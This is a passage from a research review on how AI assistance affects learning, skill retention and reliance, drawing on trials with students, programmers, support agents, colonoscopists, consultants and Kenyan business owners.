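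Students talked to the guarded tutor so little that the trial provides little evidence about whether doing so helps or harms learning, but it is good evidence about what happens when a school district supplies one. It also suggests that designing a tutor to prevent learning loss may fail because students who want the answer can stop asking once they find that the tutor won't give it.

The strongest positive results come from tutoring that left less to the student's initiative. Oreopoulos and Low describe several such trials:

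- Kestin and colleagues had Harvard undergraduates take one physics lesson in an active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, on a test straight afterward.
- Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, in eleven schools in Ghana. Two sessions a week in school raised students' growth in math scores by about 0.36 SD.
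- In five British secondary schools, Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi opened a tutoring chat whenever a student's wrong answer revealed a misconception. Chance decided whether a human tutor wrote the messages or an AI drafted them for a human to check. Students did at least as well with the AI drafts.

These are larger effects than Tennessee's, over shorter periods. And Google DeepMind and Eedi's result belongs partly to the human who vetted every message.

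Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found a gain of 0.19 SD (interval 0.08 to 0.29). Someone who had read only about the Turkish trial would probably have expected a loss. The average combines very different tools and comparisons, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one chatbot.

### Months and years

None of the trials above with an ordinary chatbot lasted longer than a semester. The only evidence for longer periods is observational, and the most detailed comes from Strömberg and colleagues, who have 30 months of school records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare students who had used it with those who never had.

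| Outcome | Full change after starting to use AI | Time until the full change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | About 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | 64 minutes to about 45 | About 6 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | About 6 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | About 2 years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | About 2 years |

Damage to learning can happen well before it shows up in entrance exam scores two years later. A monthly exam tests what the class has just covered, whereas an entrance exam tests several years of material, most of which a student who began using AI last January had learned before then. The loss in entrance exam scores grows as AI-assisted work makes up more of what the exam covers. A parent or teacher who waited for those scores would find out about the problem late, and homework scores would have been reassuring the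 whole time.

These figures may not show the effect of AI alone, because neither who started using it nor when was randomly assigned. Something else may have changed at the same time. For example, a student who loses interest in school in October may start copying homework from a chatbot that month, and would have done worse on exams anyway. Users and non-users had nearly identical scores beforehand, which is evidence against a slow decline that had already begun, but not against a sudden one. Strömberg and colleagues reply that sudden declines this large almost never happen without AI. Only five students who weren't using it declined by more than 20% over six months, and such declines were just as rare in 2022 and 2023, when few students had AI.

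That reply is strong for the monthly exams but weaker for the entrance exams, which students take only once, so the researchers can't check whether users' and non-users' scores followed the same trend before the users started using AI. The starting dates are also a problem because they come from students' memories. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for an AI tool, but some may have registered long before they used it much, which would make the loss appear to build up more slowly than it did.

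The size of the loss is harder to believe. The students' study week shrank by only about 5% to 6% because they spent less time on homework, yet their monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD. Part of that fall is an artifact of averaging scores over many subjects, which narrows the spread between students. But in math alone, scores still fell by 0.84 SD, about four times the loss in the Turkish trial, even though the percentage losses were similar (22% and 17%). Strömberg and colleagues suspect that students who outsource their weekend homework also outsource other schoolwork, and then understand less in class. Something other than AI may also account for some of the estimated loss.

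Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than nearly all non-users, and the losses were concentrated among those who finished this quickly. AI users who took as long as non-users had similar exam scores. Students chose how long to work, so the comparison isn't causal, but it is consistent with much of the harm coming from studying less. The loss after five months of AI use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers were adapting.

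Another observational study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), used ten years of data from the American math practice and testing platform ALEKS rather than students' own reports. Students can paste the platform's word problems into a chatbot in seconds, but its graph problems require them to read and move a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Fifth graders, who presumably had less access to chatbots, showed no change.

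In supervised placement tests, college students' odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would take a student from 60% right to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the same comparison showed a large rise, as one would expect if students were using AI during the test. The supervised estimate rests on only about 6,700 answers, and its interval runs from a fall of 44% to a fall of 2%. Rismanchian and colleagues also can't see which students used AI. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than AI use why students would get worse at word problems under supervision but better at them without it.

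### Which designs protect learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 causal papers, most of them randomized trials, for Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026. Forty-two of the papers are about tools for students. A language model did the first round of screening, and many of the papers are preprints on college students, so the review isn't firm evidence about schools. The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects.

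Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned how learners were steered to use the same AI tool. Random assignment gives better evidence than asking people how they used the tool, because it removes the self-selection that confounds Liu and colleagues' comparison. Steering people away from having AI do the work raised later test scores in four of the six experiments, usually by 0.13 to 0.22 SD. In one of the other two, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

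Withholding answers has a mixed record, though it gets most of the credit for the guarded tutor's results in Turkey. In an online experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues include, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better on the later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Among 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, Fütterer and colleagues found no difference between standard ChatGPT and a version with added prompts about motivation and study strategies. Meyer reports in *Highlights from Stanford's AI+Education Summit* that Guilherme Lichand's team at Stanford found a learning loss in middle-school students' creativity despite guardrails.

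An answer may teach something after an attempt but prevent learning before one, which would reconcile the Turkish experiment with the results of Cao and colleagues. Their students received the answer as feedback on their work, whereas the Turkish students could ask for it before doing any. However, requiring an attempt first hasn't worked reliably. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment with college students that found no significant benefit from it. They suggest that the content of the help matters more than its form. The Turkish tutor had solutions and notes on typical mistakes from teachers who knew the course, which a generic instruction to be encouraging and give hints can't replace.

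Some of the more promising features control the practice problems rather than the chatbot's replies. A five-month Python course gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor and randomized whether their practice problems came in a fixed order or one adapted to each student. The adapted order raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.15 SD. In an American middle school experiment, adding an AI tutor to math software produced a significant gain on the practiced material only when students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, a requirement that makes it hard to finish without learning anything.

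The review found no evidence yet on whether gains from any of these designs last beyond the short term. Walker and colleagues also cannot say which features matter most, so they advise schools to test each tool in the setting where they plan to use it and to check how well students later work on their own.

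## Deskilling and failure to acquire skill at work

Schools regularly test students without help, but employers rarely test their staff this way. If a worker does badly on the day the assistant is down, they may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may just need an hour to adjust. People often call all three "deskilling", but they have different causes and require different tests to detect.

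- Deskilling happens only to people who already had the skill. An experienced doctor who relies on software to point out small growths may get worse at spotting them.
- Failure to acquire skill means a beginner never develops it because the assistant does the work that would have taught it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses that name for it.
- A withdrawal dip is a temporary fall in performance just after the help disappears. A support agent might spend the morning waiting for suggestions that don't come, and be back to normal by the afternoon.

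*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to hand a task to AI can be reasonable even as the skill declines. It considers deskilling the most visible of the problems it describes, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Failure to acquire skill is easier to miss, because a beginner who learns half as much as they should have is still getting better.

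### How to tell them apart

Suppose some workers use an assistant for three months and then work without it for two weeks. The table shows invented scores on tests taken without the assistant.

| Worker | Before | Just after losing the assistant | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, never had the assistant | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Experienced, deskilling | 80 | 70 | 71 |
| Experienced, withdrawal dip | 80 | 70 | 80 |
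| Beginner, never had the assistant | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Beginner, failure to acquire skill | 40 | 50 | 52 |

A trial that tested people only once, just after they lost the assistant, would find the same 10-point shortfall in all three cases. The baseline test shows whether people had any skill to lose, and the retest shows whether the loss lasts. The beginner's score rises from 40 to 50, so the shortfall shows up only in comparison with a beginner who never had the assistant.

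*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the skilling effect $\lambda_t$ as the difference between how well people decide at time *t* once their assistance is gone and how well they would have decided if they had never had any. The paper calls a negative value "deskilling", but $\lambda_t$ is −10 for all three workers in the middle column. It measures the harm correctly but doesn't distinguish losing a skill from failing to acquire it.

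Working alone for two weeks also gives workers practice, so a worker who recovers by the retest may have relearned the skill rather than had it all along. This may not matter much to an employer, because losing a skill does little harm if it comes back in two weeks.

The tasks also have to be comparable. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that doctors probably get more AI support on difficult cases, so poor results after heavy support may only reflect how difficult the cases were. It recommends first measuring what each doctor can do without AI, then testing them later on matched cases, again without AI.

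Scores earned with an assistant are no substitute for testing people without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Participants who never asked for help improved substantially between the two solo rounds. For those who did ask, forecasts of their final solo scores based on their assisted scores were too high by an average of 0.22 on the study's scoring scale.

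### Programmers learning a new library

The most cited randomized evidence about skill at work is a short online experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

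According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (SD), several times what Bastani and colleagues found among students in Turkey. But with 26 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true loss could be modest or very large.

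The largest gap was on debugging questions, which required people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, but the result fits their screen recordings, in which people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also one of the skills programmers need to check AI-written code.

People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI may still save programmers time. In the last pilot, people with AI were significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin therefore added syntax hints for the main study. Coding agents also require much less typing than a chat window, but Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with them.

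They also sorted the AI users by what they did on screen.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
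| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and those in the last three about 69%, slightly better than the people without AI. But people chose these patterns themselves, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the 86% comes from two people, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations prevents the loss.

The result is evidence of failure to acquire skill rather than deskilling, because no participant knew Trio beforehand. The study was also not a field deployment. Participants earned a flat $150, were told to work as fast as they could, and took the quiz minutes later. A programmer who needed Trio for a real job would keep running into its errors over the following weeks, and might catch up or might keep handing them to the assistant and fall further behind.

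One hour is little evidence for The Next Web's headline that juniors using AI "never learn to debug". More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that even experienced programmers can fail to acquire a skill when they have to learn something new.

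Running this experiment in a workplace would be hard. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to a platform that let them record screens.

Help from AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practiced using a robot to stitch a wound in a model kidney, and some of them were shown the path an expert's instruments would take. Those who saw the path did better than the control group in three sessions without the guidance. One plausible reason is that the guidance only showed them the movement, so they still had to make it themselves.

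### Customer support and the outages

Better evidence about real jobs comes from customer support, where companies record almost everything. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small American businesses with problems such as payroll and lost passwords. The assistant, built on a GPT model, followed each chat and suggested replies. Its makers trained it on past conversations and marked which came from top performers, so in a sense it passed on the best agents' habits.

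This was an observational study of a staggered rollout, not a randomized trial. Managers chose who got the tool and when, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, and the researchers estimated the tool's effect using difference-in-differences. The company first ran a randomized pilot of about 50 agents, but the researchers did not know who was in the control group.

The tool helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Agents with two months of experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The newer agents had the tool's help, so their performance doesn't show how much they had learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" because the agents may simply have been following suggestions.

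The tool sometimes went down for a few minutes to a few hours. One morning in September 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. These outages served as unplanned tests of how agents worked without the assistant. If agents had become dependent on it, their chats during outages should have taken longer than before they first got the tool.

Chats during outages were about 15% to 25% shorter than before the tool arrived. Agents who had used it for only a month were barely faster than before, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement was limited to agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Agents who mostly ignored the tool didn't speed up during outages, which is evidence that the improvement didn't come from ordinary experience on the job.

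This is the most direct evidence that a workplace assistant taught people something, and it counts against both dependence on the tool and a dip in performance when it is taken away. I am less convinced than I would otherwise be because chats during outages were even shorter than chats with the tool working, which were only 10% to 15% shorter than the old baseline.

 

That pattern suggests that the chats during outages differed from the usual ones. Outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and some agents kept receiving suggestions while others lost them. The researchers also knew how long each chat took, but not whether it solved the problem. An agent who had become worse at diagnosing problems could still finish quickly by giving a wrong answer.

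### A randomized trial at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, later tested a similar tool on 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). For four weeks in early 2024, about half of the agents, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The agents who had it used a suggestion in 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of them never used one.

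| Outcome | Intention-to-treat effect |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.04 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No detectable change |

Customers were a little happier, but they came back with the same problem after about 38% of chats, as often as before. Ni and colleagues explain that the tool gave agents no new powers, such as the authority to approve refunds. Customers of agents who used the tool also wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures.

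The averages may hide a harm to good agents. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth, where repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Top agents who used the tool seem to have spent more time in other chats, leaving customers waiting.

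These differences between groups are probably exaggerated, because people chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time (regression to the mean). Among agents with the tool, the bottom fifth's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the analysis attributes essentially all of that rise to the tool. Some agents who had a terrible month would surely have improved without it, and some top agents would have slipped. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the best agents, and they found no strong sign of regression to the mean when they checked for it.

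The trial can't show whether anyone gained or lost skill. Alibaba gave the tool to all agents the day after the trial ended, so the researchers never compared the two groups working without it.

### Doctors who had used AI to find growths

The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations that find at least one is a standard measure of quality. The AI used is software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, not a chatbot.

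Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before the centers introduced AI and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", and notes that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

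The trouble is that every doctor got the software, so there was no control group. Several other things changed, or may have changed, at the same time:

- **The patients.** *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports published objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Such differences can matter a great deal. In a Norwegian study, doctors found a sizable polyp in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.
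- **The workload.** Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may look less carefully. The study didn't report how long they spent looking, which might have settled this.
- **Luck at the start.** The decline was larger at centers with higher detection rates beforehand. The researchers found this surprising, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

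*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if doctors had lost skill. The result doesn't establish deskilling, but it is a good reason to run a trial.

A longer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting change. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they lost it. The study was planned in advance but not randomized, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

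| Share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's before-to-after change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, though, the interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors' result is harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and some of them might have improved more over that time without AI. Because the study had no control group, it can't rule out this kind of failure to acquire skill.

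Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss in Poland may have been temporary, which would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This explanation is possible, but the studies also differed in their patients and in what they counted as a find.

Other follow-ups are reassuring but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better independent work. With so few doctors, one unusually good trainee could produce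 that result.

### Which claims have randomized evidence

Shen and Tamkin's experiment and some of the student trials provide randomized evidence that using AI assistance can keep people from acquiring skills. In Liu and colleagues' randomized online experiments with fractions, participants performed worse immediately after the help was removed. Nobody retested them later, so it isn't clear whether they had learned less or were only temporarily affected by losing the help.

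The evidence for deskilling is weaker. Nobody has randomly assigned experienced workers to months with or without an AI assistant and then tested them all without it, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, the Polish one. Still, deskilling has happened to pilots, and it would be surprising if other professions were immune.

There is also little evidence on failure to acquire skill in actual jobs. According to The Next Web, a May 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* on trainee doctors acknowledges that there is no direct evidence from medical training. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study of how people practice elite skills, so it can't show that AI caused the changes it found. It cites Shen and Tamkin for the causal claim, but their study covered only 52 people and one afternoon's work.

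A trial of deskilling would not have to be enormous. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one would take about 800 unassisted colonoscopies in each group, and somewhat more because each doctor performs many of them. The Norwegian study collected over 5,000. A trial would be even easier in customer support. If Alibaba had switched its tool off for a few days before giving it to everyone, it could have compared the unassisted work of 2,895 agents who had used AI for four weeks with that of 3,045 who hadn't. Because those agents were new, this would mainly have tested whether they had failed to acquire skill. To test for deskilling, a company would need to do the same with experienced agents after they had used AI for longer.

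## Overreliance: accepting help that is wrong

Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better by checking it or working alone. It can make workers do worse even if they lose none of their skills. The opposite mistake, underreliance, means rejecting output that is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on searching for information with chatbots, points out that underreliance gets less study, though it can do as much harm.

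| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | Good decision | Underreliance |
| Assistant is wrong | Overreliance, if the user could have done better | Mistake caught |

An online experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, supplies real numbers for this table. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw the overall advice and nothing else, and its decisions split like this:

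| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 50.8% | 24.2% |
| Advice was wrong | 14.1% | 10.9% |

People accepted 56% of the wrong advice (14.1 out of 25) and rejected 32% of the right advice (24.2 out of 75). They were poor at telling the two apart, since they accepted right advice only slightly more often (68%) than wrong advice. Their decisions were right about 62% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

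The 56% is an upper limit on overreliance, because every group in this experiment had advice, and somebody who knows little about cars would have misjudged many of those prices without any.

Overreliance also differs from dependence, which here means using an assistant often. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles with optional hints that were always correct, so nobody could overrely on them. The 24 heaviest users still did worse afterwards without hints than people with similar starting scores who had never asked for one, putting 4.2 of six objects in the right place, against 5.0. People chose how often to ask, so the hints may not be the cause. Someone who consults a chatbot only once a year can still overrely on it by accepting a wrong answer.

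Trust is an attitude, and people don't always act on it. Someone in a hurry can copy a chatbot's answer despite distrusting it. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a misleading assistant less when the interface offered or required steps to verify its answers. The result doesn't show whether fewer of them would have acted on a wrong answer.

### A more accurate assistant can make a team less accurate

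Suppose an insurer replaces an assistant that gets 90% of claims right with one that gets 95% right. The handlers knew the old one was unreliable, so they checked every claim. They rarely see the new one fail, so they check one claim in ten. When they check, they find 80% of the mistakes, and they never reject a right answer.

| Out of 1,000 claims | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's mistakes | 100 | 50 |
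| Claims the handlers check | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes they catch | 80 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 20 | 46 |

The assistant's error rate has halved, but the number of wrong decisions has more than doubled. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy and *c* is the share of its mistakes that people catch, the team's error rate is $(1-a)(1-c)$. A benchmark can measure *a* but not *c*, which depends on how busy and skilled the handlers are and whether they check the assistant's work. A tester could find all 50 of the new assistant's mistakes without knowing that handlers would miss 46 of them.

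*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of AI agents for not measuring how reliable a person and an AI are together. In one of its examples, a person who catches 80% of hazards works with an AI that catches 60%, and together they miss only 8% (20% times 40%). This assumes that the person stays just as careful. If the AI's presence makes them relax until they catch only 50%, the pair misses 20%, the same share the person missed alone.

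An assistant that is more than 98% accurate would beat the insurer's old team even if nobody checked its work. Checking also takes time. At five minutes a claim, the handlers save 75 hours by checking less and let through 26 more wrong decisions, which is worthwhile unless preventing a wrong decision is worth more than about three hours of work.

A better assistant can also do damage when people think about every case. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who chooses between two answers by adding up the evidence:

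$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

Here $\ell_H$ is the worker's own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the AI's, and $\beta$ is the weight the worker gives the AI. Positive totals favour one answer and negative totals the other. The worker and the AI may both draw on the same source, such as a textbook, in which case the worker counts the shared evidence twice. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already had. Kong and colleagues show that if $\lambda > 1 - \beta/2$, a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate. At full weight ($\beta = 1$), this requires the worker to have already had more than half of the AI's evidence. The loss can be small. By their formula, a worker who is right 76% of the time alone falls to about 75% when a weak AI only repeats part of what the worker knows.

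Records of 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b show mostly underreliance. AI raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than the people using it, and giving it the right weight would have added about 2.6 points.

### The consultants

The best-known evidence of overreliance among professionals is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns the April 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomized 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers call it a "laboratory-in-the-field" experiment.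 The consultants' results could affect their bonuses, but they worked on set tasks rather than for clients.

About half of the participants did 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing an idea for a new shoe. Those who had AI completed 12% more of the tasks than those who didn't, worked about 25% faster and got much higher marks.

The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying notes from interviews with insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given all the material and the instructions.

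| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Graders' score for coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The fall averages 19 percentage points across both AI groups. (The abstract has "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%.) The control group's results show that the AI users could have done better alone, so this is overreliance. The graders, who didn't know the right answer, found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong, and a client presumably would have too.

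The result comes from a single task, which the researchers designed and pretested so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. It therefore shows that skilled people with something at stake can overrely on AI, but not how often they do so in their normal work. A current model might well solve the case, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new release can bring a task within AI's abilities.

### The Kenyan businesses

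A trial in Kenya was a true field deployment, because its participants were running their own businesses with their own money. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 small business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and gave the other 318 business guides from the International Labour Organization. Owners with the assistant could ask it anything, such as how a coffee seller should politely refuse credit. Owners in both groups reported their revenues and profits in seven surveys between May and November 2023, four of them after the assistant became available.

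On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%. The loss was statistically significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects at once (p = 0.02), but the gain was not (p = 0.09). Each half was compared with its own control group, so the split can't be just weak businesses recovering and strong ones slipping back.

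The reason for the split is less certain than the split itself. Both halves asked similar questions and got similar answers, which usually mixed generic suggestions with ones that fitted the business. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker owners more often acted on the generic advice, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which raised costs or reduced revenue without fixing anything, while stronger owners picked out the tailored ideas. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomize which suggestions people followed. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues (2024) estimated the loss at 8% and suggested a different explanation, that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems.

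It is also debatable whether this is overreliance, since "lower your prices" can be right for one shop and wrong for another. The definition still fits if these owners would have done better by ignoring the suggestion, and the control group's results indicate that on average they would have. It seems clear that grading the assistant's answers would not have revealed the problem, because the owners who lost money and those who may have made it received much the same answers.

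In customer support, the weakest workers gained the most from AI. Otis and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the advice. Most earlier experiments used well-defined tasks on which the suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad, so the user's judgment mattered little. Advice on running a business mixes good and bad suggestions, so the user has to choose among them.

### Do stronger models make it better or worse?

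As models improve, mistakes may become rarer, so there would be fewer to accept. But people may also check less, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

People respond to how often they see an assistant fail, though less than one might expect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, assigned at random. They then bid for the right to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents per task, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. People bid more for the better tool but still undervalued it badly, perhaps because they had to write the prompts themselves. The experiment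 measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people accepted its mistakes.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) comes closer to the insurer's problem. People answered questions about videos with a helpful assistant until the last round, when the researchers, without telling them, replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to about 20% among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but was only 5 to 9 points below the control group's among those who had. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, people who hadn't watched the relevant part gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones.

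*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with online participants on difficult questions, including science problems and detecting deception. The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions. People working without it were right on a bit more than a quarter of those, or 8.9% of all questions. Under the definition used here, accepting the model's other wrong answers, where working alone wouldn't have helped, is overreliance only if the person could have found the mistake by checking.

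Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. It rose by 17 points where the model's suggestions were right, but by only 5 points where the model was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

These results suggest that the insurer's reversal is less likely than it first seems. It can happen only if the handlers start out catching more than about half of the mistakes. In the used-car experiment, people with plain advice caught 44%, and the mistakes they accepted made up 14.1% of all decisions. Halving the advice's error rate, from 25% to 12.5%, would leave fewer wrong decisions even if everybody stopped checking. The share of mistakes that people accept can therefore grow while the number of accepted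 mistakes falls. The reversal is more of a worry in jobs where people now check well, such as auditing or dispensing medicines.

All of this evidence comes from short online tasks. No published field deployment appears to have randomly assigned workers to a weaker or a stronger model from 2025 or 2026 and counted how many of the model's mistakes they accepted.

### Remedies and what they cost

A warning that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it is not a good remedy if it only makes people more suspicious in general. If people reject 100 answers at random from an assistant that is 95% accurate, they lose about 95 right answers to avoid about 5 wrong ones. A remedy has to help people reject the wrong answers specifically, and this gets harder as assistants improve.

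Explanations often don't help people catch the AI's mistakes. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, adding them raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75% but didn't improve rejection of wrong advice (40% without explanations and 38% with them). In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging tutoring decisions overrelied more when the AI's wrong suggestions came with written reasoning. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Experience helped somewhat. When shown only the AI's label, tutors erred on 66% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 76% for online participants.

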